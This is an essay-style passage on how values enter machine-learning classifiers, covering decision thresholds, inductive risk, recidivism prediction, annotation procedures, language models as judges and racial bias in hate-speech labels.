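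Miller's position on the unused dataset is less clear than the table suggests. He accepts that a gun floating in outer space is value-neutral, because an object holds values only if there are people who rank some outcomes above others and a setting in which they could use it. Such people could still use a forgotten dataset on a server, but if every copy ended up on disks that no machine could read, the dataset would be more like the gun.

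### The co-production objection

Some critics reject the idea that values are fixed and that designers can insert them into an object. Their view, known as co-production, is that people and technologies continually shape each other, and that values change in the process. A 1 in the forum's file means "attack" only because people agree that it does. People's idea of an attack also changes, and the filter may help to change it. After a year without swearing, members might find a mild swear word more offensive than they used to.

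The way people use a system can also change what it does, even if the data stays the same. If abusive members learn to misspell their insults, the filter will stop protecting people, which is hard to explain if safety was in the dataset. The critics reply that safety was never there, and that people had attributed it to the whole arrangement of filter, moderators and members. Microsoft's chatbot Tay fits their view well. Microsoft shut it down within a day because Twitter users had taught it to post racist messages that no programmer had written into it.

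Kroes and van de Poel could say that the dataset still has the potential to protect people and that the misspellings have only changed the circumstances. This defence is weak because it could excuse any failure of the filter by calling the circumstances inappropriate.

A better reply is that users cannot change everything about an object by reinterpreting it. Miller argues that an artefact's material limits what people can plausibly make of it, and that changing it becomes harder as other things come to depend on it. When planners tried to replace a polluting highway through Maastricht with a tunnel, the local traffic system, legal rules and the city's layout made the change difficult. Users of the forum's dataset can redefine "attack", but doing so does not change the existing labels. If a new forum welcomes banter in the dialect and trains its filter on those labels, the filter will keep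 deleting comments that every moderator there considers harmless. To explain the deletions, the moderators have to refer to a standard that the labels still reflect but none of the moderators holds.

The critics are right that labels mean nothing without people who can interpret them, but many ordinary facts depend on people in this way. In Miller's example, a five-dollar bill is worth five dollars only because people share the belief that it is, and it is still worth five dollars if a few of them disagree. The values in a dataset could likewise depend on people in general without depending on its makers or current users.

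## The view that learning from data cannot avoid value choices

Defenders of the value-choice view claim that people building a classifier cannot get from a limited set of data to a working model without relying on values somewhere. This is a claim about how classifiers are built, while Pitt and his critics argue about finished objects. Philosophers who write about machine learning mostly accept the value-choice view, and *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the ideal of value-free machine learning "dead and buried". But some of the best-known arguments for the view prove less than they seem to.

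### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a developer has four comments, with "You idiot" and "You are a liar" labelled as attacks, and "Thanks for the edit" and "That date is wrong" labelled as harmless. A rule that flags insults and a rule that flags the word "you" both classify all four correctly. Only the second rule would flag "Could you add a source?", and nothing in the four comments favours either rule. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Many rules fit the same data, so choosing one requires something besides the data.

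More data helps only up to a point. A harmless comment containing "you" would eliminate the second rule, but if every insult so far has been short, the data would still fit a rule that flags insults only in comments of under a hundred words. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson traces the problem to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to be like observed ones. Assuming that they will be alike doesn't help the developer much, because both of the original rules rely on new attacks resembling old ones, but in different ways.

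*Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) explains a mathematical version of this point that computer scientists have proved. According to the "no-free-lunch" theorems, for every learning algorithm there are possible situations in which it will probably do badly. An algorithm can learn from examples only if it favours some rules over others from the start. This preference is called its inductive bias, and "bias" here is not a criticism.

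This does not yet show that the developer needs a moral or political value. Most people would choose the insult rule because they know that friendly comments often contain "you", and this is factual knowledge even though it comes from outside the four comments. Showing that underdetermination forces a value choice takes a further argument, and the strongest one concerns mistakes.

### How much evidence is enough

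Richard Rudner gave the classic version of this argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). A scientist who tests whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient can never be completely certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Because a mistake could kill people, they should demand more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work, because how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

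Rudner was writing about the point at which a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), finds the same risk in earlier steps, including one that closely resembles annotation. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats they had dosed with dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in the 1990 evaluation could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they took a majority vote.

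A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous, which may impose needless costs on industry, while counting none of them may contribute to rules too lax to protect the public. Douglas thinks pathologists have to weigh these outcomes when a slide doesn't settle the matter. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver.

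In her view, concern for public health can affect how much evidence a pathologist needs before calling a growth cancerous, but it is not evidence that the growth is cancerous.

Some philosophers reply that scientists should leave the consequences to whoever uses their results. Douglas answers that users often can't weigh the consequences, because they never see the earlier decisions. A regulator receives a count of tumours but not the borderline slides. Similarly, an engineer who downloads a dataset with one label per comment can't see where the annotators were unsure or which kind of error they chose to risk.

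### Deriving the threshold

For a classifier, how much evidence is enough can be expressed as a number. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from the idea that a decision-maker should choose the action with the lower expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is an attack, C_FP the cost of a wrong flag (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed attack (a false negative). For simplicity, suppose correct decisions cost nothing.

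Flagging the comment is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving the comment alone is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN). Dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

***p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

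If a wrong flag and a missed attack are equally bad, the threshold for flagging is 0.5. If a wrong flag is four times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 0.8. Only the ratio matters, so the threshold stays the same if both mistakes become twice as bad.

The ratio of harms can also be calculated from the threshold. A threshold of *t* implies that a wrong flag is *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a missed attack, so 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of nine and 0.99 to a ratio of 99. The seemingly small change from 0.9 to 0.99 makes a wrong flag count eleven times as much relative to a missed attack. Anyone who stores a threshold has therefore fixed a ratio of harms, even if they didn't think about it.

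These costs need not be financial, and they usually fall on different people. A wrong flag hurts the author of a harmless comment, while a missed attack hurts its target. Surveys might show how upset each person gets, but someone still has to decide how much one person's deleted joke matters compared with another's humiliation. A single threshold also gives every missed attack the same weight, from a sneer to a death threat. Elkan allows costs to vary from case to case, so a bank could rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

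Engineers who never consider how bad each kind of error would be still make a value choice. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms maximize accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. That may be reasonable for some purposes and terrible for others. Johnson imagines a program that recognizes human shapes with 75% accuracy, which would be acceptable for switching on office lights but not for helping a self-driving car avoid pedestrians. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* gives the real example of a system trained to classify pastries that later learned to identify cancer cells. A threshold chosen for pastries would be right for cancer cells only by chance.

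The ratio is right only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and using a classifier in a new place can make them inaccurate. Suppose attacks make up 10% of the comments in a training set but only 1% of those on the forum that uses the filter, a gap similar to the one between the combined Wikipedia dataset and the random sample. Relative to harmless comments, attacks are eleven times rarer on the forum. If attacks and harmless comments otherwise look the same in both places, a comment that scores 0.8 has only a 27% chance of being an attack there. A moderator who chose 0.8 because wrong flags seemed four times as bad as missed attacks would be treating missed attacks as almost three times as bad as wrong flags.

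### Predicting who will commit another crime

The consequences are much more serious in criminal justice, where American judges use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Biddle (2020) argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* that value judgements affect the design of such software throughout. Its developers must frame the problem, select data, balance accuracy against ease of explanation, adopt a conception of fairness, choose the form of the output, and decide how much to disclose.

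Selecting data includes deciding what counts as reoffending. Nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so developers commonly use rearrest instead, much as a health programme might use the cost of past care as a measure of need. Someone who commits a burglary and is not caught then counts as not having reoffended, while an innocent person whom the police arrest by mistake counts as a reoffender. Johnson notes that arrest data are known to encode systemic bias against Black people. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, a model can predict rearrest very accurately and still exaggerate how much more crime people there commit than people elsewhere. Using convictions would avoid some of these errors but miss more crimes, so developers have to decide which errors are more tolerable.

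The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that produces risk scores. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined more than 7,000 uses of the program and found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Other researchers then found that COMPAS was fair by a different standard, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

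Both findings can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and in each group police later rearrest 60% of the people rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 50, of whom 30 rearrested | 20, of whom 12 rearrested |
| Rated low-risk | 50, of whom 10 rearrested | 80, of whom 16 rearrested |
| Share of those not rearrested who had a high-risk rating | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
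| Share of those rearrested who had a low-risk rating | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

A rating means the same thing in both groups, but people in group A who are not rearrested are three times as likely to have a high-risk rating as their counterparts in the other group. Mathematicians have shown that, outside special cases such as perfect prediction or equal rates of rearrest, no program can give scores the same meaning in both groups and also equalize the rates of both kinds of error. Developers have to decide which inequality to accept. Johnson sees this as a dispute about inductive risk. Critics of COMPAS argue that a false alarm does more harm to Black defendants, whom the system already treats worse. Its defenders reply that judges without the software would probably be more biased.

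Designers cannot always choose between models by accuracy either. COMPAS collects 137 features, but *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) found that a simple linear predictor was just as accurate. Two equally accurate models can still disagree about particular defendants, so the choice between them may matter a great deal to someone awaiting bail.

A developer might try to avoid value choices by reporting only a probability and leaving the decision to the judge. In fact, the company's guide for practitioners presents COMPAS as a tool for the first stage of assessment, before anyone interprets the result or makes a plan. Rudner anticipated this move and replied that a scientist who announces a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and could be wrong about that too. Critics object that being 70% confident in a hypothesis isn't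 the same as accepting it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument needed repair but defends his conclusion about scientists who advise policy makers.

Johnson allows that software might come closer than people do to only reporting probabilities, but points out that most machine-learning programs also classify cases. The recidivism example suggests a simpler answer, which is that even a perfectly calculated probability is the probability of a chosen outcome, in this case usually rearrest. That choice remains even if the judge sets the threshold.

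### Whether accuracy and simplicity are neutral

Engineers who want to keep values out of the learning itself still need something besides the data to choose between rules. They could rely on "epistemic" values, which are supposed to help people find the truth. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn's list of these included accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories. Johnson argues that even these cannot be separated from social values, and develops two versions of an argument by the philosopher Helen Longino.

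According to the *justification argument*, people need social reasons to choose one epistemic value over another. Longino contrasts consistency with novelty, which favours theories that depart from accepted ones. If accepted theories have overlooked women, preferring consistency will help to keep them overlooked, while preferring novelty may not. Engineers face similar choices, such as between a simple model and a more flexible one that can capture differences between groups. Johnson says they will probably have to justify their choice by appealing to what the program is for and where people will use it, which depend on social and political facts. If they appeal to another epistemic value instead, they will have to justify that one too.

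According to the *constitutive argument*, an apparently neutral value such as simplicity can have social content because of the world in which people apply it. US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored average differences in metabolism. About twenty years later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and that many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Johnson thinks the researchers who ran the original trials were pursuing simplicity, but in a society that treated men as the standard case. She makes a similar point about the loss function, the measure of error that a learning algorithm tries to reduce. If engineers want it to match how serious mistakes really are, it will reflect whatever makes those mistakes serious.

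The Ambien example is powerful, but it doesn't show that simplicity is itself a social value. A single dose based on women's metabolism would have been just as simple, so a preference for simplicity can't explain why the researchers used men's. The social assumption entered when they decided whose body to treat as typical. The example is still a good reason to distrust anyone who defends a design merely as "the simple one".

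### Sterkenburg's reply

Sterkenburg accepts that value judgements are inevitable in machine learning, but thinks Johnson reaches this conclusion too quickly. He uses Ward's distinction between values as causes and values as reasons. The view that learning from data cannot avoid value choices is true but trivial if it is about causes, because people decide to tackle a problem before they design an algorithm for it, and the results then affect other people. He therefore asks about the engineers' reasons, which can motivate a choice or justify it. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing home votes for better healthcare benefits for the elderly. Profit motivates him, but the needs of the elderly may still justify his vote.

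Sterkenburg then looks for epistemic reasons in the design of the learning algorithm, setting aside the choice of data and the decision to use the finished model. He divides the algorithm into a general learning rule and assumptions about the particular subject. A standard rule chooses, from a set of candidate classifiers, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the set is restricted enough and there are enough examples, mathematicians can prove that this rule will probably find a classifier almost as accurate as the best in the set. Engineers therefore have a reason unrelated to taste or politics to prefer a simple, restricted set, because the guarantee of accuracy depends on it.

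Researchers can also have epistemic reasons for their assumptions about the subject. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. They designed the network around what they knew about images, including that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. This assumption narrowed the range of rules the network could learn, and they built it in because they thought it was true.

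Sterkenburg also uses this example to answer Ravit Dotan, who argues from the no-free-lunch theorems. Dotan claims that accuracy is no basis for choosing between hypotheses without further assumptions, and that other epistemic values then lack a purely epistemic justification. On this view, social values are natural candidates to fill the gap. Sterkenburg replies that engineers can fill it with their beliefs about the problem.

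Sterkenburg has two more objections to Johnson. First, her argument relies on the social context in which engineers work, but theorists developed the general learning rules without any particular application in mind, and an engineer can rely on their proofs. Second, he doubts that Hume's problem helps her. If nothing ultimately justifies learning from experience, then social values don't justify it either. Johnson suggests that people must stop asking for justifications somewhere, and that deciding where to stop is a practical decision. Sterkenburg finds this natural, but says it assumes a theory of justification on which designers have to make such a decision.

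In the second half of his reply, Sterkenburg concedes that evidence doesn't force some of the choices made in machine learning, and that convenience helps to settle them. The guarantee of accuracy assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data, and theorists make this assumption partly because it simplifies the mathematics. LeCun's team used a training method that needed a smoother measure of error than the number of mistakes, so they minimized the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. They also had to choose the network's starting values. Sterkenburg adds that choosing the measure of error, or loss function, is partly a matter of defining the problem, so social considerations may affect even the part of the work he tried to isolate.

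He leaves open whether convenience is one of the ethical and social values that interest Johnson. Counting it as one seems a stretch, since an engineer who picks a formula because it is easy to calculate hasn't taken a position on how to treat anyone. His examples therefore show that designing an algorithm must involve non-epistemic judgements, but not that it must involve moral ones.

For classifiers that sort comments or defendants, though, his reply affects the argument for the view more than its conclusion. He doesn't dispute that values affect the choice of training data or the decision to use a model. He also sets aside inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument for the view. Even with excellent epistemic reasons for every feature of the algorithm, a developer would still have to decide whether rearrest is an acceptable proxy for crime.

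### From the makers' choices to the finished classifier

The value-choice view therefore establishes that when mistakes can hurt someone, the people who build a classifier cannot determine from the data alone which mistakes to risk. They remain responsible for that choice even if they use a default setting. But Pitt could accept this conclusion about the builders. He already grants that engineers weigh cost against safety when they design a ceiling, and denies only that their value judgements become part of the concrete. Sterkenburg, too, treats the claim that an algorithm is value-laden as a claim about its designers' choices.

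Whether a stored threshold carries a value depends on which account of values one uses. A comment filter with a threshold of 0.8 will keep treating a wrong flag as four times as bad as a missed attack, provided its scores are accurate, even if everyone who now runs it would prefer another ratio. Miller defines a value as a basis for ranking states of affairs in terms of what people care about, and this ratio seems to fit that definition much better than a rule that sorts comments by length. Kroes and van de Poel would first ask whether anybody chose the number for the sake of a value, such as free expression. If an engineer just left the setting at 0.5, their account would give no reason to say that it embodies a value.

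The threshold of 0.425 that Wulczyn and colleagues used can also mislead people about the team's values. If someone reads the model's scores as probabilities, it implies that a wrong flag is about three-quarters as bad as a missed attack. The team never made that judgement, because they chose the threshold only to count attacks accurately. But if a moderator deletes every comment that scores above 0.425, the filter will remove some people's harmless comments to protect other people, with a balance between the two that nobody chose.

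## Does labelling facts keep judgement out?

A developer who worries about annotators' values might ask them to report an item's features instead of judging it, and have a program apply the rule. For example, a school that bans fried food would ask annotators whether a photo of a meal shows any, and the software would reject the meal if they said yes. The school's values would then be in its written policy, where parents could read them and object, and the labels would record only facts.

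*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes OpenAI's method for scoring a chatbot's replies. A language model estimates whether various propositions are true of each reply, and rules then rank the replies by these estimates. One proposition is that the reply contains judgmental language criticizing the user's request. This is supposed to be a fact about the reply, but deciding whether a sentence is judgmental takes some judgement.

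### Four invented codes

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether this procedure gives the same results as asking people directly. They wrote four codes, each listing three features, and an item broke the code if it had any of them:

- **Clothing:** high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt.
- **Meals:** high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
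- **Pets:** a dog that is large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance.
- **Comments:** negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language.

The team collected 2,000 photos or comments for each code, and 20 crowd workers labelled every item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, workers did not see the rule and said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker marked at least one feature. In the normative condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The two procedures should give the same result, because only the features matter under the rule.

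Workers who were asked about features gave answers that amounted to a violation more often under all four codes. The share who did so was on average 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and pets, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The average gap, regardless of direction, was about 20 points for meals and pets and 10 for the other two. Workers also disagreed about the features themselves. Those who did not know the rule reported 11 of the 12 features more often than those who did.

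### One school meal, judged twice

Suppose a photo shows baked fish, some chips and a spoonful of peas. The numbers below are invented, but the 20-point gap is typical for the meal code.

| | Workers asked about features | Workers asked about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| High sugar content | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Significant amount of fried food | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
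| Violation | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Majority label | reject | serve |

In the left-hand column, three workers ticked both fried food and too few vegetables, so 12 ticked at least one feature and the program rejects the meal. Yet for each of the three features, most workers said the meal did not have it. The program rejects the meal because it counts the minority with doubts about the chips together with the minority with doubts about the peas. The workers in the right-hand column had the same doubts less often, and most of them would serve the meal.

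With only 20 workers in each group, a split of 12 to 8 could easily happen by chance, so the researchers would not have counted this meal as significantly different. The share of items that differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Among contested items, where at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest, the share for meals reached 63.32%.

The figure for comments is weak evidence by itself. The researchers tested each item at the 5% level, and such a test can flag up to 5% of items when there is no real difference. The average shift across all 2,000 comments is better evidence, but that shift is small. The large effects in this experiment came from food and dogs, which limits its use as evidence against content filters.

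### Did the workers just need more context?

The meaning of "high skin exposure" may depend on whether the clothes are for an office or a night out. The researchers therefore added a condition in which workers knew the setting but still answered only questions about features. For example, workers learned that the clothes were for an office or school, or that meals should be "healthy and wholesome".

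The extra context did not close the gap. For meals and pets, it made no significant difference to the answers, and up to half of the contested items still differed significantly from the normative condition. For comments, mentioning that they should be "respectful" raised the share of differing items from about 4% to 10%. Asking about compliance instead of violation had no significant effect, nor did asking for the judgement after the features instead of before.

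### What the models learned

The team then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against the judgements of workers who had read the rule. Under all four codes, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. Accuracy fell by as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% label noise (errors in the training labels) or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.54%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.12%. However, the comment results varied a lot between training runs, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

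These results depend on taking people's direct judgements as the right answers. A school that wanted a strict policy might prefer the descriptive labels and consider the other workers too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people ought to settle the facts first or reach a judgement and then justify it. They point out that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting what they found to be true. The experiment does show that a developer who wants to reproduce people's decisions cannot assume that feature labels will do it.

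### The benefit of the doubt

The researchers suggest that workers gave items the benefit of the doubt when a judgement might harm someone. Wrongly calling a spoonful of peas too small is only a factual error, but declaring a violation could get somebody into trouble. A worker who is 60% sure might therefore tick the feature but not call the meal a violation, much as a threshold of 0.8, set high to avoid false accusations, would require. In MIT News' *Study*, Balagopalan says that normative decisions are generally more lenient, but that the team did not explicitly test why.

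The results fit this explanation badly in one respect. The gaps were largest for meals and dogs, and smallest for the codes under which a person could be judged to have dressed or written badly. If workers were mainly trying to spare people, the gaps for dress and writing should have been the largest. This isn't decisive, because the features also differed in vagueness. Two people are more likely to disagree about whether a meal has a full serving of vegetables than about whether a shirt has writing on it.

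Workers may instead have considered what the rule was for. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people about rules whose wording and purpose can conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy disturbances. Bringing in a well-behaved guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while bringing in a squawking parrot violates only the purpose. Both wording and purpose affected people's answers. A worker could similarly have passed the fish and chips because the meal seemed wholesome overall. The added-context condition doesn't exclude this possibility, because those workers knew the purpose but did not have to decide whether anyone had broken a rule.

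Arithmetic may explain part of the gap. If a worker has a 10% chance of wrongly ticking each of three features, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong tick is 27%. But this can't explain the whole gap, since it also appeared in single features.

The experiment has other limits. All the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and lived in the United States or Canada, and the team had not yet tested experts such as doctors or lawyers. The team picked items in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary stream of photos or comments. As far as the workers knew, their answers would not harm any real pupil or tenant. The classifiers were also small and are now very old. They could only imitate labels, whereas a current language model can take the rule itself as input.

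### Whose standard the annotators apply

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw a different distinction using some of the same words. They call annotation "descriptive" when it invites annotators to express their own beliefs, and "prescriptive" when it asks them all to apply one set of beliefs given in guidelines. A sociologist studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a platform enforcing its policy needs prescriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues think many datasets are useful for neither purpose because their makers never decided which kind they wanted.

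In one experiment, researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 for annotators asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 0.15 for those given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 for those given detailed guidelines. Telling people to apply a definition was therefore not enough to make them agree.

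Balagopalan and colleagues say that both of Röttger's methods are descriptive in their own sense, because both ask what a post is like and not whether it breaks a policy. The two distinctions can be combined:

| | Annotators' own standard | A prescribed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Question about features | Do you find this comment threatening? | Does this comment contain a threat, as the guidelines define one? |
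| Question about a violation | Should the forum remove this comment? | Does this comment break the forum's rule on threats, as the guidelines explain it? |

Neither team tested whether detailed guidelines would close the gap between the two rows. Such guidelines might do so by specifying how many peas make a serving. But someone would have to choose that number, so the judgement would move from the annotators to whoever wrote the guidelines. One advantage is that people could read the standard and argue with it, which they can't do when each of 20 annotators applies a private one.

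### Language models as judges

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of the gap with a language model as the judge. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 160 AI-written answers, half of which human annotators had found faithful to their sources. Sonnet passed 41% of the faithful answers when each had to pass ten separate yes/no checks, 75% when it read the same checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, and 81% when it had no checks.

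The mechanical procedure was again harsher than the free verdict, even though nobody was being accused of anything. Asgari and colleagues calculate that if ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of good answers will pass all ten. The ten checks did catch more of the unfaithful answers, 95% against 88% for the free verdict.

Their other results show that splitting up a judgement doesn't always make it harsher. On reports about computer security, six hand-written checks passed 96% of correct reports when the checks were given as a list and 98% when they were given as a paragraph. A set of twelve checks written by a model passed only 4% in either form, mostly because they included requirements that weren't part of the task. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four language models were more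 accurate on two datasets when they judged the whole at once than when they judged piece by piece, by as much as 15.5 percentage points, but judging piece by piece was at least as accurate on another dataset.

A model that gives a single verdict may still be stricter than a person. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two models and three human annotators judged whether replies fitted a documented cultural norm. The models were stricter in about 86% of the disagreements, though the comparison used only 105 human labels. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 which state's law applied in a car accident case. It reached the legally correct answer every time, whereas 61 federal judges had done so in 52% of cases. Their earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (2026), found that GPT-4o, like law students but unlike federal judges, ignored how sympathetic a war crimes defendant seemed.

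*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional stories barely changed how eight language models applied explicit rules. The effect was about a hundredth of that found in people, though the human figures came from other studies of similar decisions. Such models might show little gap between the two procedures, because their direct verdicts would already resemble applying the rule mechanically. But Nunes and colleagues found that language models, like people, consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording. They found this even in cases written after the models were trained, so the models were not just repeating published answers.

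Posner and Saran doubt that human judges are in error every time they depart from the law. When the law sets a flexible standard, judges may be using the discretion it gives them. But mercy doesn't explain the rulings in the accident case, which looked rather random and did not favour the more sympathetic party.

More detailed instructions can make language models less strict. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models posts from the social network Bluesky. With only short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the number of posts flagged.

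Two other comparisons sound relevant but measure different things. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed older models 928 home surveillance videos. Gemini never said that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police in about 45% of cases. This gap is the reverse of the one in the meal experiment, but someone can sensibly call the police without being sure of a crime. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, asked six models which of two equally qualified candidates was likely to succeed and which should. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more likely to treat the candidates equally when deciding who should succeed than when predicting who would, while GPT-5.5 made little or no distinction. Their "descriptive" question is about what will probably happen, not which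 features an item has.

### What the three views make of the gap

Pitt could accept all of these results. Workers made different judgements because researchers asked them different questions, and he would say the values belong to the workers and the researchers. His view is less helpful once the labels are in a file. Suppose two schools have the same policy and aims, but one trains its software on feature labels and the other on direct judgements. The first school will reject more meals, and the schools' values don't explain the difference.

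Defenders of the embodiment view can cite the labels in support, but nobody designed the descriptive labels to be harsh. The accounts therefore disagree about this case, as they did about the forum's bias against a dialect.

The value-choice view fits best if the benefit-of-the-doubt explanation is right. The workers would then resemble Douglas's pathologists, who had to decide which mistake to risk when a slide was unclear. If the gap instead comes from small errors adding up, the workers may not have weighed any harms. But the developer would still have to choose between two questions that lead to different mistakes, and the photos don't show which mistakes are worse.

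Researchers could test the explanation by varying the harm that a wrong answer would cause. They could randomly assign workers to say either whether a meal contains nuts or whether it breaks a rule against nuts. They would tell some workers that a wrong rejection leaves a child without lunch, and others that a wrong approval could send a child with an allergy to hospital. Each rule would involve only one feature, so errors could not add up across features. The researchers should also keep the answer format the same, especially if they include language models, because *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the grading scale can alter models' scores on subjective tasks.

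If workers weigh harms, those worried about the allergy should find more violations than the workers who only look for nuts, which would reverse the original gap. If the worried workers are just as lenient as before, the benefit-of-the-doubt explanation is probably wrong.

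## Whose judgement does a label record?

An annotator who marks a comment as offensive may be giving a personal opinion. The label may also reflect what people from the same group tend to find offensive, or what the client paying for the labels asked for. Or the annotator may have had no opinion until asked. The stored label is the same in every case, so a developer who wants better labels can't tell from it alone whether to change the annotators, the instructions or the question.

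### Tweets in African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. They used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not exclusive to them. Tweets with a higher estimate were more likely to be labelled offensive or abusive. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the larger one.

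Those correlations don't prove that annotators misjudged anything, since the tweets in the two dialects may have differed in content. The smaller collection came from searches for terms in a hate speech database. The team therefore trained a classifier on each collection and looked at its mistakes. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English.

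The team then ran both classifiers on a separate set of 56 million tweets. The classifiers gave hostile labels to African American English about twice as often. When the team compared users by self-reported race, the ratio was about 1.5. These ratios describe the classifiers, not the annotators, and they show bias only if tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, an assumption the team states openly.

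An experiment gave more direct evidence about annotators. Three separate groups of crowd workers rated 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the tweets. The second also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third had to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

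| | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is this offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in each condition, so the extra information must have changed the answers. Some workers probably understood the tweets better once they knew the dialect. If so, their original labels recorded a misreading more than their values. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the team acknowledges. About three-quarters of the workers were white.

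### Beliefs and backgrounds

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, studied how ratings vary with the person giving them. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five contained swearing, five were in African American English without swearing, and five expressed anti-Black views without swearing. The participants also answered questions about seven attitudes, including how harmful they thought hate speech was and whether they denied that racial inequality exists. In the second study, which was closer to ordinary annotation, 173 participants rated a total of 571 posts. Each post received ratings from two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants.

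In the first study, raters' beliefs were more strongly related to how they rated the anti-Black posts than their race was. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, or about a third of the variation between raters. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

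The result was weaker for posts in African American English, where participants' racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating the posts as racist, explaining less than 1% of the variation. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. In the second study, where some posts also contained swearing or slurs, conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

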